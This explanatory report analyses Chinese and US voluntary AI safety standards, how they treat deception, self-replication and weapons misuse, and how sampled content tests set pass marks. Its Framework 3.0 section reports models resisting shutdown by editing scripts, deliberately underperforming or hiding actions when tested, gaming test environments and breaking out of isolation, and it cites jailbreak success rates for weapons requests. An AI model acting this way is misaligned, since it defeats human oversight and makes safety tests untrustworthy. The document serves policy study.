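# Non-Binding National AI Safety Standards and How They Become Enforceable

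## What a non-binding national AI safety standard is

A non-binding (or voluntary) national AI safety standard is a set of requirements or recommendations for AI systems that a government or national standards body publishes and that carries no legal duty or penalty of its own. An early example is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts most of the country's AI safety standards, wrote it for companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public. In one sentence, the committee told these companies to be cautious with AI that might be able to deceive humans or copy itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making biological or chemical weapons. That sentence was not legally binding on its own, but the document set the terms of the safety assessment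 that companies submitted when they registered a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator of public generative AI services, in a process called filing.

### Standards, laws and what lies between them

A law is a rule that a legislature enacts and courts enforce. Regulations are also binding, but ministries and agencies make them under powers that a law gives them. China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, are regulations that the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* ranks TC260's texts below the Interim Measures, which govern the services directly, while the committee's texts add more specific and practical requirements.

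A guideline is advice on how to do something well. A code of practice describes how people in a trade ought to conduct themselves, and the people who will follow it often help negotiate the text. The name does not determine the legal status, since some codes are purely voluntary, while others are backed by a statute that requires courts to take them into account.

"Standard" is the least settled of these words. In the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a standard is a document from a recognised body with rules, guidelines or characteristics for products, "with which compliance is not mandatory". A document of the same sort with which producers must comply is a "technical regulation". But the vocabulary that the international standards organisations ISO and IEC share allows a standard to be either mandatory or voluntary, and Chinese law follows that broader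 usage. A mandatory Chinese standard for a product is therefore a standard in Beijing and a technical regulation in trade law. (The trade agreement also leaves out services, which are what many AI standards address.)

Even trade lawyers find it hard to distinguish mandatory standards from voluntary ones. In a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body treated the US labelling conditions as mandatory, although anyone could sell tuna in the United States without the label.

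### "Shall", "should" and "may"

Drafters of standards use a few auxiliary verbs as technical terms. According to Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, "shall" introduces a requirement that the user must follow, "should" recommends one possibility among several, and "may" gives permission.

A company has to satisfy the "shall" statements in a voluntary standard only if it wants to claim that it meets the standard, in which case it must satisfy every one that applies to it. International standards contain both requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should"). *Role of Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, contrasts ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risk that consists largely of "should" statements, with ISO/IEC 17065, a list of requirements for the bodies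 that certify products.

Chinese uses 应 (*yīng*) for "shall" and 宜 (*yí*) for "should", and TC260 often puts both into one provision. In the Chinese original of TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), the list of keywords that providers use to detect forbidden content *shall* be comprehensive and *should* contain at least 10,000 entries. Under the document's assessment rules, provisions with 宜 have no effect on the overall result. A provider with 3,000 keywords could therefore still report full compliance if it could defend the list as comprehensive.

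English translations can mislead here. In the translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, providers "should" carry out a safety assessment when they file, but the Chinese sentence has no auxiliary verb and reads as a plain instruction. The translation also uses "should" for questions that a model "should" refuse to answer, where the original has 应. The sentence on deception and self-copying also has 应, which makes it a requirement under the drafting convention, but only to pay attention and take care, not to achieve a particular result.

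A standard can be full of "shall" and still not say how much risk is acceptable. NTIA points out that some standards offer ways to measure a risk without setting the level beyond which it is unacceptable. Leaving out that threshold helps standards stay current as technology changes, and it also reflects standards bodies' reluctance to settle disputes about values by themselves. But it means that customers and governments cannot infer from a company's compliance that it has reduced its risks to an acceptable level. NTIA concludes that separate legal or regulatory requirements are needed to set the norms and compel anyone to follow them.

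### Who writes the texts, and how they rank

China has a formal hierarchy of standards, most of which comes from the Standardization Law. The legislature revised this law in 2017, and NPC Observer's tracking page, *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*, last updated in August 2025, lists the revision as the current text. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, provides an English version, *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 2 recognises national, industry, local, social organisation and enterprise standards. The last two reflect what SESEC's *Standards and legislation in China* describes as a move from government-led standard-setting to a "dual supply" by government and market.

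In China, usually only a national standard can be mandatory. Mandatory national standards have the prefix GB, from *guobiao*, "national standard". They cover health, the safety of life and property, national security, the environment and the basic needs of economic and social management. Ministries organise the drafting, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves publication or delegates the approval. Companies may not make, sell, import or supply a product or service that does not meet a mandatory standard.

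Recommended national standards, which have the prefix GB/T, are one step down, and the state only "encourages" their adoption. Technical committees of interested parties, such as TC260, draft them. For example, GB/T 45654-2025, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), contains basic safety requirements for generative AI services. TC260 proposed the text and administers it. The Standardization Administration and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Its drafters came from state institutes, universities and companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, so some of the firms it applies to helped write it.

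Technical documents and practice guides rank lower still. Article 2 does not list them as standards, and TC260 publishes them itself. Practice guides give working advice on narrower matters. One from 2023 covers the labelling of AI-generated content, and China Briefing (2026) reports two more from January and May 2026, on general principles and on ethics for AI applications. A technical document can become the basis for a national standard, as TC260-003 (2024) did for GB/T 45654-2025. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk for the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI given while that standard was being developed, Ng described it as voluntary like its predecessor but more authoritative.

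The United States has no comparable ladder for AI. The main author of its non-binding standards is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that does measurement and gives advice but does not regulate AI companies. In January 2023 it released its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use by any organisation that designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI. A profile applies this general framework to one technology or sector, and is also voluntary. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote the profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, and NIST has begun another to guide operators of critical infrastructure towards specific practices.

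The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable AI systems, in August 2026, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), it had not released the text by September. Outsiders cannot follow or check a framework they cannot read, and by the definition at the start of this section it is not yet a standard.

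In the United Kingdom, a non-binding standard is usually a code of practice from a government department. For example, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI in January 2025.

### Showing that a system conforms

Conformity assessment is any procedure that determines whether a product or organisation meets a standard. The cheapest form is self-declaration, in which the company checks itself and announces the result. TC260's 2024 document lets a company do this or hire an outside assessor. Either way, the assessor marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and has to support every "conforms" with evidence. If the company does the assessment in-house, its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the legal part sign the report.

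Self-declaration can have legal consequences. Article 27 of China's Standardization Law requires companies to disclose which standards they follow, including recommended ones, and their products and services must then meet the technical requirements of those standards. A company that falls short is open to civil liability under Article 36, even if it was free not to follow the standard in the first place.

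In a third-party audit, an outside firm examines the company's evidence and reports what it finds. The report's value depends on the standard the auditor used. In comments to NTIA, the accounting firm PwC objected that, without generally accepted standards, the word "audit" does not convey how much work the auditor did or how much assurance the findings give. The research organisation GovAI said that few people or organisations had the expertise to audit cutting-edge models.

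In certification, an independent body goes beyond an audit by attesting in writing that a product, process or organisation meets a named standard. Certifiers have their own requirements to follow, such as those in ISO/IEC 17065. Accreditation is a separate check on certifiers' competence.

Governments can also do the testing themselves. NIST has measured the accuracy of companies' face-recognition software since 2002 and has found differences by race and gender across many algorithms. In July 2026 it announced a broader programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). The results of such tests can show whether a system meets a requirement only if someone has also set a pass mark.

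### Four dangers

Much of the detail in existing standards is about ordinary matters such as data quality, privacy and unlawful content. Four terms cover the more severe dangers.

Deception is model behaviour that leads users, developers or evaluators to false beliefs, including beliefs about the model's own abilities. This definition is based on the effect on people and leaves open whether a model can intend anything. An isolated factual error is a marginal case. The main concern is a pattern of behaviour, such as a model performing much worse on a safety test than it can.

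Self-replication means that a model makes and runs a working copy of itself without human authorisation. The authorised copies that developers routinely make do not count. A stolen file that never runs does not count either, although the theft is a security breach. To replicate itself, a model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that training produced), move them to a computer with enough capacity and start the program there.

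CBRN misuse is the use of an AI system to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The danger starts with a person, and the model may be doing exactly what that person asks. The initial public draft of NIST's generative AI profile puts "CBRN Information" first in its list of risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Deception could contribute to it because people cannot correct a fault they have not detected, and self-replication could contribute because switching off one copy does not stop the others. According to China Briefing, TC260 added loss of control to its list of AI risks in September 2025, in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

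### Legal force and practical force

A text has legal force when a court or regulator can impose a consequence on someone for departing from it. It has practical force when people follow it because something they want depends on it, such as a registration, a contract or a customer's trust. A standard can have considerable practical force without any legal force. China Briefing describes Chinese GB/T standards as formally recommended, but frequently used by regulators as the benchmark for judging compliance with binding laws. It also expects state-owned enterprises to ask for conformity with a new standard in their tenders before any law requires it.

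However, the practical force of these standards varies and is hard to observe from outside. The CSET translators of GB/T 45654-2025 say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in the Chinese industry. Companies may also face legal risk for ignoring non-binding content in a standard. Miesner and Mattiuzzo warn standards committees that, if a claim arises, a judge may conclude that a company knew of this content and should have followed it.

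A voluntary text can gain either kind of force through registration requirements, incorporation by reference into a law, reissue as a mandatory standard, presumptions of conformity, safe harbours, consumer protection law, negligence law, government contracts and informal government pressure.

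## What the standards say about deception, self-replication and weapons misuse

National AI safety standards deal only briefly with deception, self-replication and CBRN misuse, and seldom require developers to do anything specific about them. In February 2024 TC260 named all three, at least in part, in a technical document, but it left them out of the national standard it developed from that document. It has since written about such dangers at greater length in a series of governance frameworks, which are not standards. In the United States, NIST has published detailed suggestions on weapons misuse, but little about models that deceive people or copy themselves.

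### The clause in TC260-003

TC260 released TC260-003, its technical document on generative AI services, on 29 February 2024. The sentence on severe risks comes last in chapter 4, the general provisions. In CSET's translation, TC260 tells providers that they "shall pay close attention" to generative AI's long-term risks, be cautious with AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and focus on security risks such as the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

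These duties only require providers to pay attention. The clause does not oblige them to test a model for deception, record the results or hold back a model that seems dangerous. A provider would not break the rule just because its model misled evaluators, and it could argue that it had complied if it had assigned an employee to follow research on deception.

The scope is also loose, because "AI that may have the ability" to deceive could be the provider's own model or anyone else's. The clause covers biological and chemical weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones. TC260 called the risks "long-term", which implied that they were less immediate for the chatbots companies were registering at the time.

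Other provisions in the same document are much more exact. A provider must assess a source before collecting training data from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy" information as Chinese internet rules define it. A provider that builds on another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that can be adapted to many tasks) must choose one that is on file with the regulator. An assessor can check the first rule by sampling the data and the second by looking at a register.

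The safety assessment that providers submit for filing covers chapters 5 to 8, on training data, models, safety measures and matters such as keyword lists. It does not cover chapter 4. The document's main quality measure, the "sampling qualified rate", is the share of samples free of the 31 risks listed in an appendix, such as forbidden political content, discrimination and the infringement of people's rights. A provider could therefore complete the assessment without mentioning deception or weapons.

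The companies knew what they were being warned about, since some of them, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI, helped to draft the text. So did the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute that later took a leading part in TC260's work on AI safety.

### The removal of the clause

In May 2024 TC260 published a draft national standard based on the technical document. *AI Safety in China #21*, a 2025 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that the draft omitted the technical document's reference to deception, self-replication, malware and weapons, and that TC260 did not restore it in the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, which the Standardization Administration issued on 25 April 2025.

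The final standard kept most of the technical document's core provisions and added new ones. Providers whose services support several languages now have to test in each of them, and models that run on a user's own device have to meet equivalent standards of content moderation. The Standardization Administration issued two companion standards on the same day, one on the data used to train and fine-tune models and the other on annotation, which means labelling examples for a model to learn from. Between the draft and final text of the annotation standard, TC260 cut the share of annotations that must be about safety from 30% to 3%, but added a minimum number for each risk. These requirements all address the same 31 risks as before.

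The text lost its only mention of the most severe dangers when it became a national standard and gained authority. Concordia AI thinks the three standards address risks in models already in use rather than frontier risks, the dangers that may come with the most capable models.

One possible explanation is that the standard is built around things a provider can sample and count, and no one can score a duty to be cautious. Another is that Chinese policy advisers thought the dangers remote. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted the possibility of losing control of artificial general intelligence, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. That report came well after the removal, so it is at best indirect evidence of what the drafters thought in 2024.

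Lack of interest is a less convincing explanation, because within about four months of the draft, TC260 published another document that covered several of the same dangers in more detail.

### The governance frameworks, 2024 to 2026

That document was the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has revised every September since. The frameworks have neither the GB nor the GB/T prefix and fit none of the Standardization Law's categories of standard. They set out types of risk, technical countermeasures and governance measures, followed by guidelines for developers and users.

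Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the latest framework was not mandatory, but that regulators could measure companies against it. Wen also expected companies that followed it voluntarily to gain credibility with users.

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 9 September 2024. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which presents the text in English, TC260 wrote it to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments, companies, research institutes and others. Its section on misuse includes the risk that AI will greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This is wider than the clause in TC260-003,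 which left out nuclear weapons. A passage about the future describes how AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called this a "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

TC260 therefore had loss of control on its list a year before version 2.0, to which China Briefing credits the addition.

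Version 1.0 has more concrete countermeasures for weapons misuse than for self-replication. TC260 recommended that developers select training data strictly to exclude sensitive data from high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An auditor could ask to see how a developer filtered the data, but the framework does not define which data are sensitive or how much of it may remain.

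**Version 2.0** followed on 15 September 2025. SESEC reports that TC260 kept the first version's structure but refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them. TC260 now also described how extremists or terrorists could use models to get around existing controls on knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It said that models learn relevant theory from their broad training data and can look up more.

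According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the new version reflected growing concern about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. TC260 worried, among other things, that criminals would turn open models into "malicious models". But the paper also shows that the matching countermeasure was weak, because it was phrased as something that "should be strengthened", which does not commit anyone to a particular step.

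The grading principles could matter more in the long run. They sort AI systems into five grades of risk according to where people use them, how capable they are and how widely they have spread. The grades do not restrict anyone by themselves, but later drafters can use them to attach heavier duties to more dangerous systems.

**Version 3.0** is from 14 September 2026, and TC260 presented it at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits the Chinese government with issuing it. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), from the state news agency, reports more precisely that TC260 issued the framework under the guidance of the CAC, and that one of the CAC's own technical centres helped to write it. The regulator therefore helped to produce the standard that Wen expects it to use as a measure.

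TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has the clearest treatment of deception among the standards. It covers deception under "model safety risks", the first group in its classification, in an entry on behaviour that departs from expectations. According to the entry, a model trying to complete a task may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safeguards. The model may even actively deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

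A box beside the entry gives examples, which TC260 attributes to reports from the industry:

- After users told them to shut down, some models kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models that detected a test deliberately performed worse or covered up what they had done, in order to get a more favourable result.
- Some models exploited flaws in their test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems.

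TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests less reliable.

In its 2024 clause, TC260 called this danger a long-term risk, but it now describes it as something models have reportedly done. TC260 relies on second-hand reports and does not name the models, but Chinese researchers have found similar behaviour in their own experiments. In a Fudan University study that Concordia AI summarised in 2025, researchers gave models scenarios that hinted, openly or subtly, that they were in a test, then read the models' written reasoning for signs that they had noticed. More capable models were more likely to change their behaviour to look safe.

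Version 3.0 describes several abilities that a model could use to copy itself, such as taking permissions and outside resources without authorisation or breaking out of an isolated test environment. TC260 also lists the theft of model weights as a risk of computing infrastructure, but there it is concerned with flaws in chips, scheduling platforms and networks. A model could do any one of these things without making a working copy of itself, so they are not evidence of self-replication.

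In the preface, TC260 raises the related possibility that AI will improve itself in a self-accelerating loop. It calls for attention and vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will then exceed what humans can predict and control. This language is close to that of TC260-003 and just as hard to enforce.

The framework's general principles call for preventing the abuse and malicious use of AI and for always keeping it under human control. TC260 also wants work on common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that it does not consider the existing ones sufficient. On 10 September 2026, four days before the release, Concordia AI published a brief on how China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and risks from AI combined with biology.

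TC260's version 3.0 gives cyberattacks far more space than TC260-003, which mentioned only malware. It describes agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools) that begin with a legitimate goal, then plan an attack and carry it out unprompted. Such attacks do not fit easily into the division between people who do harm with AI and AI that escapes control, and a standard written for only one of these could miss them.

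In a longer version of Wen's interview, carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer says that version 3.0 draws red lines by listing prohibited conduct in the download and use of open-source models. A prohibition in a non-binding framework has no penalty of its own, but it is much clearer than a call for something to be "strengthened".

### From framework to standard

TC260 intends to turn parts of the frameworks into standards. In January 2025 it published the AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), a plan for the standards that would put version 1.0 of the framework into practice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that these technical plans covered frontier risks. Including a standard in the plan does not commit TC260 to a date or wording, and companies cannot comply with the standard until it is written.

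Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, from spring 2026, points out that TC260 had not updated the blueprint to match version 2.0 of the framework, which was already half a year old. Version 3.0 has since added to the changes that any revision has to cover.

A dedicated AI Safety Working Group, WG9, is now responsible for revising it. TC260 announced the group on 20 March 2026, and its mandate includes proposing a structured system of AI safety standards. Previously, a special group on emerging technologies handled AI along with subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. Its four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency response team, an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT),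 a think tank under the industry ministry.

At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring ways in which countries could recognise each other's test results. The priorities that TC260 published four days later are more down-to-earth:

- the classification and grading of AI applications
- assessments of how mature an organisation's AI security is
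- services that imitate human beings
- the safety of agents
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

None of these items names deception, self-replication or weapons. Standards for agents and guardrails could well cover them, because version 3.0 describes AI agents taking permissions they were not given, and guardrails stop models from answering questions about nerve agents. The grading item also takes up an idea from version 2.0 of the framework. But urgent practical problems seem to have driven the list at least as much as Zhou's concerns about the future. In early 2026 the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an AI agent, led several Chinese agencies to issue security warnings, and TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, using and removing it safely.

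CAICT has gone further in naming the risks, though in a test programme rather than a standard. Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, has a new category for frontier safety that includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. According to Concordia AI, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories, and it was unclear when CAICT would test for the rest and publish results. Since a CAICT official is a vice-chair of WG9, the benchmark may still influence what the working group writes.

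### The American texts

NIST's main text on generative AI is AI 600-1, the profile by Autio and colleagues published in final form in July 2024. It lists twelve risks and some 200 suggested actions. The risks are in alphabetical order, so weapons come first, under "CBRN Information or Capabilities". That entry covers easier access to dangerous information and to design capabilities, such as specialised AI tools that could help someone design a harmful molecule.

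NIST was cautious about how serious this risk was. It cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what they could find with a search engine. The models tested are now long out of date. In a lecture published in March 2026 and summarised by Concordia AI, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said that the threat of CBRN misuse had already risen from "low" to "medium".

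The suggested actions are more specific than anything in TC260-003. One is for organisations to set up a test plan and a response policy before they develop highly capable models, and to check periodically for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities. Another is to have a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. An outsider could ask a company for either plan to see whether it exists, but the company could reply that it had not adopted the suggestion.

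NIST's April 2024 draft included "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" in its description of risks that arise between humans and AI. The final version omits this phrase and concentrates on people relying too much on a system, treating it as human or becoming emotionally attached to it. That leaves "confabulation", which is false content that a model states with confidence and that may mislead users. Confabulation fits the broad definition of deception, but it does not cover a model that hides its abilities in a test.

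NIST and TC260 thus made similar cuts within a few months of each other. NIST explained that its profile covers risks for which there was already evidence at the time of writing, and leaves out speculative ones that might come with more advanced systems. By that reasoning, self-replication did not belong in the profile in 2024. The examples in TC260's version 3.0 suggest that deception, at least, would now meet NIST's criterion.

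A separate NIST document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), is entirely about misuse. It is for developers of powerful models that could serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. A draft has less standing than a finished voluntary document because NIST releases it for comment and may still change any part of it.

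The drafts describe steps that begin before training. A developer estimates how people might misuse the planned model, decides what level of risk would be unacceptable and protects the weights from theft. It then measures the risk, deploys the model only if the risk is under control, and watches for misuse afterwards. The second draft added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. NIST let each developer decide how much risk was unacceptable, so two companies could follow the same steps with the same results and make opposite decisions about release.

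AI 800-1 does little about deception or self-replication because it addresses misuse, which begins with a person who wants to do harm. This is odd because the term "dual-use foundation model" comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which defined it partly by a model's potential to escape human control through deception or obfuscation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, days after the second draft of AI 800-1 appeared. The revocation did not by itself withdraw NIST's publications, which had never bound developers.

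### Texts from other governments

The G7 governments published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. It names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and the risk of models "making copies of themselves". Organisations that adopt the code commit to "devote attention to" these risks when they design tests. TC260 used nearly the same verb four months later, but the G7 tied it to an activity, so a company that ran no tests would clearly fall short.

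China's official statements on weapons are narrower than its frameworks. According to Concordia AI, the government's white paper on arms control warned about AI combined with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, but did not address other kinds of CBRN misuse. A white paper states policy and is not addressed to developers, so it does not bind them.

These risks already appear in two texts with more legal weight. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models includes CBRN risks and loss of control among the risks its signatories assess. California's law on frontier developers defines catastrophic risk to include both assistance with weapons and a model evading its developer's control.

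### What separates a warning from a requirement

The table compares the main documents on the three risks. The last column gives each document's strongest recommendation to developers about them.

| Document | Deception | Self-replication | CBRN misuse | Strongest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260-003 (February 2024, technical document) | AI that may deceive humans | AI that may replicate itself | Biological and chemical weapons | Providers "shall" pay attention and be cautious |
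| GB/T 45654-2025 (April 2025, recommended national standard) | Clause removed | Clause removed | Clause removed | None |
| Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 (2024 and 2025, guidance) | Output that misleads users | A possible future danger | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Keep sensitive weapons data out of training |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026, guidance) | Models that deceive evaluators or hide abilities | Related conduct: taking resources, escaping isolation | Malicious use as a general class of risk | Prevent misuse and keep AI under human control |
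| NIST AI 600-1 (July 2024, voluntary profile) | Confident false output | Not covered | One of twelve listed risks | Suggested test plan before development |
| NIST AI 800-1 (January 2025, second draft) | Outside its main subject | Outside its main subject | Main subject, with cyberattacks | Suggested limit on acceptable risk |

A requirement makes clear who must do what and how someone else could check whether they did it, while a warning describes a danger and leaves the response to the reader. A passage's verb is a poor guide to which one it is. The clause in TC260-003 uses "shall", the strongest verb a drafter has, but names no action that an assessor could look for. AI 600-1 makes only suggestions, yet some of them identify a document that a company either has or does not have. A legislature could turn such a suggestion from NIST into a duty by changing one verb, but it would first have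 to work out what duty TC260's clause should impose.

Version 3.0 of the framework also does not clearly assign responsibility for its strongest goal, keeping AI under human control. This could be a job for developers, for the companies that deploy their models or for the state. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that the new version defines responsibilities more clearly than before, and that companies are meant to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. But it is still unclear what a company must do when, for example, its model underperforms on purpose.

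A drafter could turn that example into a requirement that the developer test each new model in conditions that look like ordinary use, compare the results with those of an announced test, and report any large difference before release. An outsider could verify every step. The drafter would still have to decide how large a difference is too large and find a test that the model cannot recognise as a test.

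In the meantime, warnings still show companies what regulators are worried about, give officials something to cite when questioning a company, and give standards committees an agreed description of a danger to start from. But even for familiar risks, China does not yet have all the tests it would need. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC centre that helped write version 3.0, told 央视新闻 that compliance testing was still incomplete, and that regular professional tests were urgently needed for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

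## Turning a provision into a test with a pass mark

An assessor can check a provision once its drafters have specified five things: what counts as a failure, which test cases might reveal one, how to draw a sample, what score is good enough (the pass mark), and who judges the results. China's standards for generative AI specify all five for forbidden content, including the number of questions. Researchers have built tests and published scores for deception, self-replication and CBRN misuse, but none of the standards described so far sets a pass mark for them.

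### The content test in GB/T 45654-2025

The Standardization Administration of China defines failure by listing 31 risks, in five groups, in an appendix to GB/T 45654-2025. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert the state or promoting terrorism. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are infringements of people's rights. The last two are badly inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks.

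The provider writes the test questions itself. It needs a bank of at least 2,000, covering every language and type of output the service offers, and should update it monthly. Each of the first 17 risks needs at least 50 questions and each of the other 14 at least 20. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the provider can distribute the rest as it likes. The provider then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people judge the model's answers. It also draws at least 1,000 for software to judge, using keywords or a classification model. The model must reach 90% both times. TC260-003 had required separate rounds for keywords and classification models, so a model had to pass three times.

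Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and culture. The second bank stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | None given | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
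| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Model outputs, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Model outputs, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
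| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The pass marks for training data are stricter than the limit for sources. A provider may collect from a website where 4% of the pages are illegal or unhealthy, but it then has to filter the material, because data with that share would fail the software check.

Only the 5% bar and the 90% mark for outputs are in the main text of the national standard. The other numbers are in an appendix labelled "for reference", though most of them were requirements in TC260-003. A provider could therefore argue that it had shown the same result by another method.

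The design has weaknesses that better statistics would not fix. A provider that writes easy questions will get a high score. The provider may also have trained its model on similar questions, since the national standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, without requiring the provider to keep those questions out of the final assessment. A model can also get a high average score despite failing badly on a few risks. If the bank has 2,000 questions, including 50 on each of four particular risks, a model could answer all 200 of those badly and still score 90%.

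A shared set of questions would make scores more comparable. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build one. The centre, which also helped draft GB/T 45654-2025, plans to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the standard's appendix. The benchmark's six dimensions include content safety, fairness and privacy, but not self-replication or weapons by name.

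### What a sample of 1,000 can show

A score from a sample is only an estimate of how a model behaves. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and 89% of a model's answers are acceptable in the long run, so it ought to fail. In a sample of 1,000, it will give 890 acceptable answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 9.9. It needs 900 to pass, which is only about one standard deviation above its average, so it will pass by luck about one time in six.

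| Long-run share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

These figures are based on independent draws from a very large pool of questions. If the bank contains exactly 2,000 questions and the model's rate on that bank is 89%, a sample of 1,000 covers half the bank, so the result varies less by chance. The chance of passing is then about one in eleven.

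Requiring a model to pass twice also helps. With two separate samples and equally good judges, the 89% model would pass both rounds only about one time in 35. But TC260-003 does not limit how often a provider may repeat an assessment, and a provider that ran a single round four times with that model would have a better than even chance of passing at least once.

Judges' mistakes can affect the result more than luck does. If a model's true rate is 88% and the judges overlook a fifth of the bad answers, its rate will appear to be 90.4% and it will pass about two times in three. The standard therefore calls for providers to have written procedures for recognising each of the 31 risks.

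A drafter who wanted to be 95% confident that a model answers acceptably at least 90% of the time could require about 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000. The existing rule is probably good enough for ordinary content, because an 89% model gives one more bad answer per hundred than a 90% model, and users can complain about bad answers.

### Why the same mark fails for weapons

With a 90% pass mark, a model could give harmful help on 100 of 1,000 requests for help with weapons and still pass. A standard could require a perfect score instead, but even that would prove less than it seems to.

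If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 3,000 failures, and even one may matter if it gives somebody a step they were missing. Testers would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

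Random sampling also misrepresents the danger, because someone who wants a weapon can choose the wording of a request and try again after a refusal. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, measures how well models' safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. In its November 2026 results, an attack seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones.

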